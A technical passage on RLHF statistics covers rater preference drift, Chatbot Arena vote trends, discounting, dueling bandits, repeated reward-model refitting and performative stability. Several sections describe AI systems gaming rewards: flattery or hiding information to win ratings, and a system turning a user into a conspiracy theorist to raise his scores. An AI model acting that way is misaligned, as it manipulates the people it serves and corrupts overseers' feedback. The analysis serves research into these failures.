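Suppose a rater compares the same two responses repeatedly, and their probability of preferring the first falls from 90% in one session to 50% in the next. They disagree with themselves 34% of the time within a session, on average, and 50% of the time between sessions. The difference of 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 change in probability, and it would be zero if the disagreement came from noise alone.

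In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

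Some of this was probably real change. The researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which constant noise would not produce. The change was not necessarily an improvement, because some participants took fewer factors into account as the study went on, which fatigue could also cause. Two weeks is also too short to show how preferences change over the months in which developers collect feedback.

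### What does a pooled fit estimate?

White and Domowitz (1982), in *Misspecified models with dependent observations*, extended the theory of misspecified models to dependent data. Shalizi (2009), in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, reviews White's later book on the subject, which covers data that are both dependent and drawn from changing distributions. Under suitable conditions, the estimator still converges to the KL projection, and the Fisher information still generally gives the wrong variance.

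For preference data, the target is easy to work out. The expected log-loss on a pair is linear in the true choice probability, so averaging the loss over time is the same as replacing that probability with its time average:

$$\bar p(\text{pair})=\sum_t w_t(\text{pair})\,p_t(\text{pair}),$$

where $w_t$ is the share of the pair's comparisons that took place in period t. The pooled fit converges to the KL projection of these averages. If raters prefer A to B 90% of the time in spring and 30% of the time in autumn, and vote equally often in both, the fit approaches 60%, which is wrong for both seasons.

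The average can also reverse a ranking that never changed. Suppose raters follow Bradley-Terry in each period, and A is always worth 1 more than B. A third response, C, is full of flattery, which raters enjoy at first and later find tiresome. C starts out level with A and ends up 2 below B. If developers compare A with C only in the early period and B with C only in the late one, the fitted rewards put A level with C and B 2 above C. B then scores 2 more than A, although raters would have preferred A to B 73% of the time in either period. The pooled votes can't reveal the mistake, because the fit matches every observed win rate exactly.

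Mathematically, time is a hidden context, like the differences between raters discussed earlier, and a rater's mood or fatigue could be another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful work, such as labelling disturbing content, might change which responses raters prefer. If these effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out as votes accumulate. If a stressed state becomes common for months and pushes choices in one direction, the pooled fit will reflect that shift. Checking that raters agree won't reveal the shift if they all work under the same conditions. The paper proposes ways to test this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.

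Drift can make a confidence interval too wide or too narrow, depending on what it is meant to cover. In the spring and autumn example, the usual formula uses a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per vote, but the variance within the seasons averages 0.15. The interval is therefore 26% too wide for the average over those two seasons. But if we treat the seasons as a sample of how raters might behave in future, the interval is far too narrow, because its width is based on thousands of votes when the sample contains only two seasons.

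### Voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please

The best evidence that judgments of AI drift comes from the Chatbot Arena study by Chen and colleagues, which found that voters increasingly rejected both answers from the same pair of unchanged models. The researchers used only fixed model versions: 33 dated releases from commercial developers and 73 models with published weights. They compared votes within each of 2,231 pairs of these models, so the arrival of stronger models could not affect the result.

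On average, raters chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of votes. This share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters wrote their own prompts, so the questions might have become harder. The log had no prompt text, but it recorded features such as language, length and difficulty tags. Controlling for these hardly changed the trend. The researchers also compared each voter's earlier and later votes, using an identifier based on the network address.

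| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad", points per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same pair, controlling for prompt and conversation features | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Same pair, easy single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

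Individual voters became stricter, and later newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier ones. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make voters harsher. This suggests that standards rise gradually, perhaps as people get used to better AI. The data can't confirm that explanation, because the average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, as did many other things.

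The first standard error in the table, 0.18, allows for shocks that affect all votes in the same week. Clustering only by model pair would have given 0.07. Studies of change over time therefore need many weeks of data as well as many votes.

Relative judgments were much more stable. Between January and August 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points, while the 95% interval for the total change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was −1.9 to +1.9 points. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering. This could be an artefact of the small number of votes and models at the time, but it means that relative judgments were not flat throughout.

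### Relative choices and absolute labels

A stricter standard does not affect a pairwise fit if it lowers the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. But the study cannot show whether voters raised their standard or started noticing more flaws. Noticing more flaws could change which response voters prefer, because it lowers the reward of a response with hidden errors more than that of one without them.

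A rising standard can also affect a pairwise fit by changing which votes are decisive. Suppose the stronger model wins 60% of decisive votes on easy prompts and 80% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it wins 70% overall. If half of the decisive votes on hard prompts become "both are bad", its overall win rate drops to 67%, even though people still prefer the same answers. Developers can avoid this by requiring raters to pick an answer and asking separately whether each one is acceptable, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

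Changes in raters' standards distort absolute labels, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five, much more than they distort direct comparisons. Suppose raters accept a response with probability σ(quality − standard). An old policy writes responses of quality 1 when the standard is 0, and a new policy writes responses of quality 2 when the standard has risen to 1. Raters accept 73% of responses in both cases, so the policies look equally good in the pooled labels. In a direct comparison, raters would choose the new policy's response 73% of the time. Something similar happened on Arena. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

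Chen and colleagues corrected for the rising standard using frozen reference pairs, pairs of unchanged models that voters continue to judge. For each of eighteen models with enough votes, they estimated monthly effects from the pairs that excluded that model, then subtracted those effects from the verdicts on the pairs that included it. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Without it, seventeen of these unchanged models would have appeared to be getting significantly worse.

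Developers of reward models can go further by including the same comparisons, with identical prompts and responses, in every batch and tracking the win rates. Detecting a change from 70% to 65% with 80% power takes about 1,400 independent votes in each period. The reference pairs also need to vary in the features that matter, because developers can't detect a growing dislike of length from pairs of equally long responses. Subtracting a common shift works only if the shift is the same for every comparison. If raters now value brevity more, the reward model needs a new coefficient for length.

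The Arena data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether raters' standards kept rising after that, or whether relative judgments stayed stable as models improved. They also come from volunteers who chose their own prompts. Paid raters with written guidelines may drift less, or may drift together whenever the guidelines change.

### How far back should the data go?

If relative preferences do drift, old comparisons reduce the variance of an estimate but increase its bias. Suppose we estimate today's log-odds for one pair from the last h comparisons, and the true log-odds change by d per comparison. The average comparison in the window is about h/2 comparisons old, so the bias is about dh/2. If each comparison contributes variance v, the expected squared error is

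$$\left(\frac{dh}{2}\right)^2+\frac{v}{h}.$$

Setting the derivative, $d^2h/2-v/h^2$, to zero gives the best window:

$$h=\left(\frac{2v}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For an evenly matched pair, v = 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. If the log-odds drift by d = 0.001 per comparison, they move by 1 over 1,000 comparisons, which would turn a 50% preference into 73%. The best window is then 200 comparisons.

| Comparisons used | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
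|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

When preferences drift steadily, collecting votes faster reduces the error, because preferences change less between one comparison and the next. Ten times as many votes per month reduce it by a factor of only 2.2, compared with 3.2 if preferences were stable. Waiting for more data at the same rate does not help, because the older comparisons fall outside the window.

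The window that minimises the squared error is too long for an ordinary confidence interval to reach its nominal coverage. At that length, the estimate has a bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so a nominal 95% interval covers the current value only 89% of the time. Halving the window to 100 comparisons raises coverage to 94% but makes the interval 41% wider.

Another option is to include time as a variable in the fit. If the drift is linear, this removes the bias but quadruples the variance of the estimate of the current value. Using all 1,000 comparisons then gives a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is better than the best window. But if the drift has recently stopped or reversed, the fitted line will overshoot.

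In practice d is unknown, and estimating it takes a long stretch of data. Frozen reference pairs help with this. The formula also treats drift as the only source of bias. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) connects drift to the misspecification discussed in earlier sections, because a drifting linear model behaves over a short block of time like a fixed model that is slightly wrong. A shorter window reduces this misspecification, but not the misspecification that comes from missing features or cyclic preferences.

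### Discounting old comparisons

A window drops old data abruptly, whereas discounting reduces its weight gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied discounting to DPO, in work that they first released in 2024. They multiply the loss on a comparison from period t by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where T is the current period and γ is slightly below 1. Under steady drift, discounting each comparison by γ gives about the same bias and variance as a window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) comparisons. A discount of 0.99 therefore corresponds to the window of 200 in the example.

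Son and colleagues prove a bound for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in m features, up to normalisation. Let B be an upper limit on the total distance that the true parameters move, and n the number of comparisons. With $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B/(mT)}$, the policy's expected reward under current preferences falls short of the best policy's by at most

$$\tilde O\big(m\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big),$$

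where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Without drift, standard methods achieve $n^{-1/2}$. If B is fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. If raters keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound increases with more data, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that Bradley-Terry is correct in every period and that developers know B.

The experiments used simulated drift. In one, the researchers spread comparisons evenly over 100 periods, labelled the early ones with one reward model and the later ones with another, and trained Llama 2 7B. When the switch came at period 81, 20% of the comparisons had the new labels, but a discount of 0.95 gave them 65% of the weight. When the switch came late and reversed nearly all the labels, discounting predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. In another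 experiment, opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting was more than 60% accurate, while ordinary DPO was about 55% accurate. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

These results show that discounting works when preferences change dramatically, but not that real preferences change that much. The simulated reversals were far larger than any change in Arena's relative votes from 2024. Discounting did no harm in a test without drift, though in theory it should lose some precision.

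A uniform discount also throws away good data from raters who have not changed. *PEARL* (2026) addresses this with selective forgetting, based on how badly the model predicts recent feedback. In one simulation, 75% of users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then did not change again. By the tenth round, the method's average reward was 3.6 points higher than a greedy baseline's. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies time-based weights to a different problem, in which a user's wishes change during a single long conversation.

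### Tracking changes while choosing the comparisons

Dueling bandit algorithms try to find the best option by repeatedly choosing two and observing which one wins. When preferences change, researchers measure performance by dynamic regret, the total shortfall relative to whichever option was best at each moment. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) distinguishes passive methods, which give old comparisons less weight, from active ones, which look for a change and then restart.

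Their active method regularly sets aside some comparisons for monitoring. For each pair, it keeps a window of recent votes, compares the number of wins in the two halves, and resets everything if the difference exceeds a threshold. With a window of 200 votes and a threshold of 20 wins, if an evenly matched pair suddenly becomes 70 to 30, the method detects the change about half of the time once the new votes fill half of the window. If nothing has changed, a given pair causes a false alarm about 0.4% of the time. Ten options make 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one false alarm per set of windows is about 15%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

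Some changes are impossible to track. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) construct an example with three options. In each round, a coin flip decides between two sets of preferences. A always beats C under one set and always loses to C under the other, while B is almost evenly matched with both. B is a safe choice because it never loses by much, but every vote on every pair looks like a fair coin flip, so no algorithm can tell which option is safe. In the worst case, the regret is therefore at least one eighth of the number of rounds. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit would rate all three options equal, even though either A or C is the clear winner in every round.

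The paper also proves that an algorithm can track important changes without knowing how many there are if preferences satisfy two conditions at every moment. The first is strong stochastic transitivity, introduced earlier. The second is the stochastic triangle inequality, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A's margin over C is at most the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy both conditions, so drift is easier to handle when the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

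Regret also depends on which winner the algorithm tracks. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, compare the overall winner, which beats every other option, with the Borda winner, which has the highest Borda count. A balanced but misspecified Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count. Let V be the total change in the choice probabilities over T rounds with K options. Ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that fade over time, the average regret per round is at most $(KV/T)^{1/3}$ for the overall winner, under the two conditions above, and $(KV/T)^{1/4}$ for the Borda winner. With ten options and an average change of 0.00001 per round, these are 0.05 and 0.10. The error of the best window also grows as the cube root of the drift. Tracking the Borda winner incurs more regret because an algorithm has to keep comparing options with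 weak opponents.

### When the system changes its raters

So far, drift came from outside. But people who spend months reading a model's responses may come to like its style, and then the choice probabilities depend on the policy π:

$$P_\pi(y_1\succ y_2\mid x).$$

Suppose raters who are used to plain answers pick a flattering response 38% of the time, while raters who have worked with a flattering model pick it 62% of the time. Both figures may be accurate, so collecting more votes can't show which one the reward model should learn. The definition of the estimand has to include which policy the raters experienced.

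*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as influencing people if their preferences develop differently than they would under an inaction policy, where the system does nothing. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of his ratings at each step, it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so converting him gives a higher total over three or more steps.

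"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives, including satisfying the person's initial preferences, their final ones, or those they would have developed without the system. Each objective either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The paper likens standard RLHF for language models to maximising final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can then score well by persuading the rater, for example through flattery or by hiding information. Discounting old votes also favours later preferences, whether or not the system caused them.

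*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, again measured against a baseline policy. Enforcing these limits would require estimating the shift. Researchers could randomly assign raters to work with either the baseline or the current policy, then ask both groups to judge the same frozen pairs. Changes that appear in both groups are ordinary drift, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the policy. This design would miss the influence of AI systems that raters use outside work.

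Developers sometimes influence raters on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training raters, or changing the question they answer, makes their choices follow a chosen preference model more closely. Changing the question had significant effects only in some settings. Such methods can reduce misspecification, but the reward model then estimates the preferences of people who have learned to choose that way. Users' preferences may differ.

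Collecting new votes does not necessarily undo unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may ask for more conspiracy content, and a reward model refitted to his latest answers would score that content highly.

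## Does repeated refitting settle down?

Developers refit a reward model after each batch of comparisons because training a policy exposes the model's mistakes. If the model is correct, the raters don't change, and the comparisons cover enough responses, refitting only makes the estimate more precise. If the model is wrong, each new policy changes the target of the next fit. The rewards may still settle, but they can settle in different places in different runs or never settle.

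### What can one round lose?

Training moves a policy towards high-scoring responses, many of which are rare in the comparisons. The votes constrain the reward model least on these rare responses. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues treat the resulting problem, reward hacking, as decision-making under model misspecification. Developers estimate a stand-in for the reward they want, then search for the policy that maximises the stand-in.

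Write r* for the reward the developers want, r̂ for the fitted one and e = r̂ − r* for the error. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises r̂ under the KL penalty, and π* the policy that maximises r* under the same penalty. According to r̂, π̂ does at least as well as π*. Its true shortfall is therefore at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e],$$

which is how much more r̂ overrates the trained policy than the best one. These averages run over responses that the policies write, whereas the votes control the error on responses in the training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, connect the two with the bound

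$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|\;\le\;C(\pi)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]},\qquad C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\pi/\pi_D)^2\big]},$$

where D is the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and π/π_D is how many times more often the policy produces a response than the data contain it. The coverage factor C equals 1 if the policy writes the same mix of responses as the data, and grows as the policy moves away.

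For example, suppose flattering responses make up 1% of the data, and the reward model overrates them by 1 but scores everything else correctly. The root-mean-square error on the data is then 0.1. If the trained policy writes flattering responses half the time, the coverage factor is 5.02, so the bound on the average overestimate is 0.502, very close to the actual value of 0.5.

The error on the data has two parts. If r° is the KL projection, then

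$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}\;\le\;\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[(\hat r-r^\circ)^2]}}_{\text{sampling error}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[(r^\circ-r^*)^2]}}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

The coverage factor multiplies both sampling error and approximation error. Sampling error shrinks as votes accumulate, usually halving when the number of votes quadruples. Approximation error stays the same however many votes developers collect from the same distribution. It also includes any difference between what raters choose and what the developers want, so votes alone can't measure it.

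Most guarantees for RLHF cover only sampling error. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, assume a correct linear reward with d features. They bound the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy by roughly √d times a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's features. Their bound removes a factor in the bound by Zhu and colleagues that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards and is about 150 if rewards differ by up to 5. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) obtains an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size under a feature-coverage assumption, but according to the paper, the strict version of this assumption often fails in practice.

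The coverage factor is $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$ if developers sample n responses from the policy that supplied the data and keep the top-scoring one. This is 2.9 for 16 responses and 8.0 for 128. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. The coverage factor is always at least e raised to half the KL divergence from the data, so a policy 10 nats away has a factor of at least 148. The bound then doesn't rule out an error of 0.01 on the data becoming an error of more than 1.

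### What can pessimism repair?

Pessimism lowers the scores of responses that the data hardly cover, for instance by ranking responses by their lower confidence limits, as in the best-of-N experiment described earlier. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. After an ordinary fit, they continue training to minimise

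$$V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\cdot\text{loss}(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the policy that samples several responses and keeps the one that r scores highest, and V_r is a policy's average score under r. The first two terms lower the scores of the responses r currently favours, relative to a reference policy. The loss on the votes increases if this contradicts the data. If no comparison provides information about a certain kind of response, lowering its score does not increase this loss, so the fit lowers it until the policy gains little by choosing that kind of response.

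On a data set of Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of the selected summaries against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. The policy performed well even though it moved far from the data, which suggests that a KL penalty can rule out good policies as well as bad ones. Their theorem assumes that raters follow Bradley-Terry and compares the result with any other policy of the same best-of-several type that the data cover.

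Pessimism corrects errors that arise because many reward functions fit the votes about equally well, but not errors in a reward function that the votes support and that is wrong for the intended use. In the earlier example with how-to and yes-or-no questions, 100,000 comparisons gave a length coefficient of 0 ± 0.012, while the true coefficients for the two kinds of question were 1.39 and −1.39. A pessimistic score would deduct at most 0.012 per unit of length, and more data would shrink that deduction without reducing the error.

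Pessimism also fails if raters reliably prefer flattery that harms them. Every reward function that fits their votes then scores flattery highly, so choosing the most pessimistic one makes little difference.

### Refitting as a map

Fresh comparisons from the new policy improve its coverage, but they also start another round. One round takes a reward model to the next through three steps:

$$r_t\;\to\;\pi_t\;\to\;D_t\;\to\;r_{t+1}.$$

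Developers train a policy on the current reward, collect comparisons of its responses, and refit. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop for any predictive model whose use changes the data. They call a model performatively stable if refitting it on the data that it generates returns the same model. If θ holds the model's parameters and D(θ) is the data distribution that results from using it, a stable θ satisfies

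$$\theta=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\text{loss}(z;\theta')\big].$$

Their main theorem gives a condition under which refitting converges to a unique stable point. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change when the parameters change. Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 may move the data distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
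- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves in every direction.
- The smoothness b limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Refitting converges if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{b}.$$

The argument compares refitting runs from two starting points. If their parameters are Δ apart, their data are at most εΔ apart, so the slopes of the two losses differ by at most bεΔ. When the losses have curvature γ, their minima are therefore at most bεΔ/γ apart. Each round thus multiplies the distance between the runs by at most εb/γ. Shrinking the distance a hundredfold takes seven rounds if this factor is 0.5 and 44 if it is 0.9. Perdomo and colleagues also construct problems in which refitting never converges because the sensitivity ε reaches γ/b.

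Reward models may not meet the condition for repeated refitting to converge. Log-loss curves very little on comparisons where one response scores far higher than the other, so its curvature has no positive lower bound unless developers penalise large coefficients or restrict the scores to a bounded range. A penalty can make refitting converge, but it also changes the point to which refitting converges.

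The policy can also be very sensitive to the reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the first response's reward minus the second's rises from −0.05 to 0.05. The probability of the first response then rises from 48.8% to 51.2% with a KL coefficient of β = 1, but from 0.7% to 99.3% with β = 0.01. Without a KL penalty, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the policy completely, so its sensitivity has no finite bound.

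### When does the loop do nothing?

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for refitting to converge. If the policy changes only which responses raters compare, and the model can represent every choice probability, then the refit does not depend on the policy. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a version of this for prediction with an unrestricted model, provided that no inputs disappear from the data. For a reward model with unchanging raters and unlimited data, the loop can therefore fail to settle only if the model is misspecified or the comparisons stop covering some responses.

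If the policy also changes what raters like, the outcomes themselves move. Hardt models an average outcome as a stable part s(x), such as a response's intrinsic quality, plus a multiple a of the prediction currently in use. Under squared loss, refitting then gives

$$f_{t+1}(x)=s(x)+a\,f_t(x).$$

If a is 0.5, the predictions converge to twice the stable part, s. If a is 1.5, they grow without limit. A penalty of δ times the squared prediction divides each update by 1 + δ, which restores convergence when δ is above 0.5. The limit is still proportional to s, so the ranking is right even though the scale is wrong.

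This reassuring result holds only if a is the same for every response. If a varies, the unpenalised limit is s(x)/(1 − a(x)), so repeated refitting favours responses that people can learn to like. For example, a response with a stable part of 1 and a = 0.5 ends up at 2, ahead of one with a stable part of 1.2 that has no influence on raters (a = 0).

### A cycle with no final winner

The three-response cycle shows how misspecification can affect refitting even when raters' preferences never change. Raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Suppose developers use 80% of each batch to compare the two responses with the highest current scores and 10% for each of the other two pairs, which is a reasonable way to find the best response. They collect unlimited votes and refit on the latest batch alone.

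If the first batch concentrates on A and B, the fitted order is A, C, B, as calculated earlier. The next batch therefore concentrates on A and C, where C usually wins, and the order becomes C, B, A. The batch after that concentrates on C and B and gives B, A, C. The following batch concentrates on B and A, which restores the first order. The top-ranked option therefore keeps cycling through A, C and B. Refitting changes every ranking, so no reward model with a definite order is stable.

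The rule for choosing comparisons matters as much as the raters. When developers concentrated comparisons on the highest and lowest scores instead, refitting reproduced each of these three orders, so the same raters produced three stable reward models. LinUCB's two self-reinforcing states were another example of multiple stable points.

Keeping all the old batches seems an obvious remedy. Suppose developers follow the same rule but refit on every comparison collected so far. The new votes then have to outweigh a growing pile of old ones before the order can change:

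| Top response | Refit on the latest batch | Refit on all batches |
|---|---|---|
| A | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| C | Round 2 | Rounds 2 to 12 |
| B | Round 3 | Rounds 13 to 89 |
| A | Round 4 | Rounds 90 to 561 |

Each response stays on top longer than the one before, and in the long run about 5.8 times as long. The top response therefore changes less and less often, but the changes never stop. The gap between the highest and lowest scores keeps varying between about 0.2 and 0.3, so the scores don't converge to a tie either. Developers who stopped after ten rounds would have seen C win nine times in a row and might reasonably have concluded that the process had settled.

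A strong KL penalty does remove the cycle. Suppose a policy writes the three responses, which are equally likely under the reference policy, and developers again refit on the latest batch. When the scores are nearly tied, each round multiplies their differences by about 0.23/β. With β = 0.5, the differences roughly halve each round and the scores settle at a tie. With β = 0.1, they more than double at first, so the tie is unstable. As the sensitivity condition implies, whether refitting converges with the same raters and the same model depends on how sharply the policy responds to the reward.

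### What do stable mixtures promise?

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard just past the convergence threshold, even when the theory guarantees that one exists. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient method. If a single stable model does not exist or is too hard to find, developers can use several models.

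Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by choosing a model at random from a collection each time they need one. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture generates. They prove that the models produced by any no-regret learning algorithm form an approximately stable mixture. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data respond to the model, so it holds even if the policy switches abruptly.

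Refitting on all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. With slopes of at most G, the expected gap from stability after T rounds is at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{\log T+1}{T}.$$

Ordinary log-loss needs a different algorithm, the online Newton step, which achieves a similar rate.

The cycle shows how limited this guarantee is. When developers refit on the latest batch alone, each reward model has an average loss of 0.709 on the comparisons it generates, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every pair. The pooled refits pass the test in the long run, because each large batch includes every pair and its loss is strongly convex for scores in a bounded range. But the winner still keeps changing, since the mixture's predictions, averaged over all rounds, can be stable even if the latest reward model is not.

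It also takes many rounds for the bound to become small. In the basic version, developers collect one new observation per round. With G = 1 and γ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.28 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 1,000, which is still more than the difference between 0.709 and 0.693. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployed models to about d·log(1/ε) for d parameters and a gap of ε, ignoring smaller factors. They also prove that if the sensitivity is at or below the old threshold, averaging the parameters of a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model. But a linear reward on 4,096 features would need thousands of deployments, and RLHF projects typically have a handful of rounds. The theorems also require a convex loss, which rules out training the whole network.

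A stable reward model predicts votes on its own policy's responses as well as any model in its family can. People may still not benefit from those responses, and a different policy might be much better.

### Four rounds with simulated raters

Researchers found early on that one batch of comparisons is often not enough. In the 2017 Atari experiments, reward models fitted only to comparisons from the start of training could lead to strange behaviour. In Pong, for example, some agents avoided losing points but did not try to score. Llama 2's developers later collected new comparisons of their latest model's responses before each new round of tuning, to keep the reward model accurate on the responses it had to score.

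Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the loop more systematically in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, the latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, answered 1,000 instructions twice. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of human raters. The researchers fitted a smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, to these labels. They then trained the policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a very small KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and judged each policy by its average score from the simulated rater, called the gold score.

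After a single round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at that distance. The coverage factor would suggest this improvement, because later reward models were fitted to data that included responses from policies that had already moved far away. But the bound itself is useless here, because at 50 nats the coverage factor is at least e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

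Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, this used four times as much data as fitting it to the latest batch alone. Fitting it to a constant-size sample from all rounds worked only slightly better than fitting it to the latest batch. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore probably came from the larger amount of data rather than from including comparisons from older policies.

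The starting point of each round's policy mattered too:

| Where each round's policy started | Result |
|---|---|
| The original model | Most reliable, but gave up the progress of earlier rounds |
| The previous round's policy | Did not recover from over-optimisation, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four |
| A blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Improved steadily but did not catch up, and could not rescue the worst runs |

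Averaging the scores or weights of old and new reward models did not clearly improve on using only the newest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score across models (a form of pessimism) came close to the results of pooling the data.

Most methods improved little after the third round. The loop may have been converging, but Wolf and colleagues do not claim this. They note that PPO can turn a small change in reward into a large change in policy, so the sensitivity condition generally fails. The average scores of the fitted and simulated raters moved closer together over the rounds, but the distributions of their scores drifted apart at large KL divergences in every round.

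The design also leaves out the failures most likely to prevent convergence. The simulated rater scores each response separately, so its preferences can't form a cycle, and those preferences are fixed, so they can't drift over time or shift toward the policy's style. Four rounds are too few to tell convergence from a slow rotation like the pooled cycle, in which the same response stays on top from round 2 to round 12. The experiments are good evidence that a few rounds of fresh data reduce over-optimisation, but weak evidence about where a longer loop would end up.

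### How much error remains in the long run?

A policy can perform well on average even if its reward model never settles. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average shortfall of an algorithm that refits after every observation. In each round, the algorithm fits a reward function by least squares to all past data, adds a bonus for uncertainty and possible misspecification, and uses the policy that maximises the result under a KL penalty. The bonus makes the method optimistic, which is useful when developers can collect more data, because the policy soon tests responses with inflated scores.

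Let ζ be the misspecification level, the largest error that the best reward function in the family makes on any prompt and response. With high probability, the average shortfall over T rounds is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{d\,\log(NT/\delta)}{T}+\zeta^2\right),$$

where N is the number of reward functions in the family, d measures the family's complexity and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term typically goes to zero as data accumulate. The second, ζ²/β, remains.

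The remaining error depends on the square of ζ because the objective is flat near its maximum. Suppose two responses have the same true reward and are equally likely under the reference policy, but the model overrates one by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the policy produces the overrated response 73% of the time instead of 50%. The only loss is the KL penalty for this shift, about 0.011. If the model overrated the response by 0.05 instead, the loss would be about 0.003, so halving the error removes nearly three quarters of the loss.

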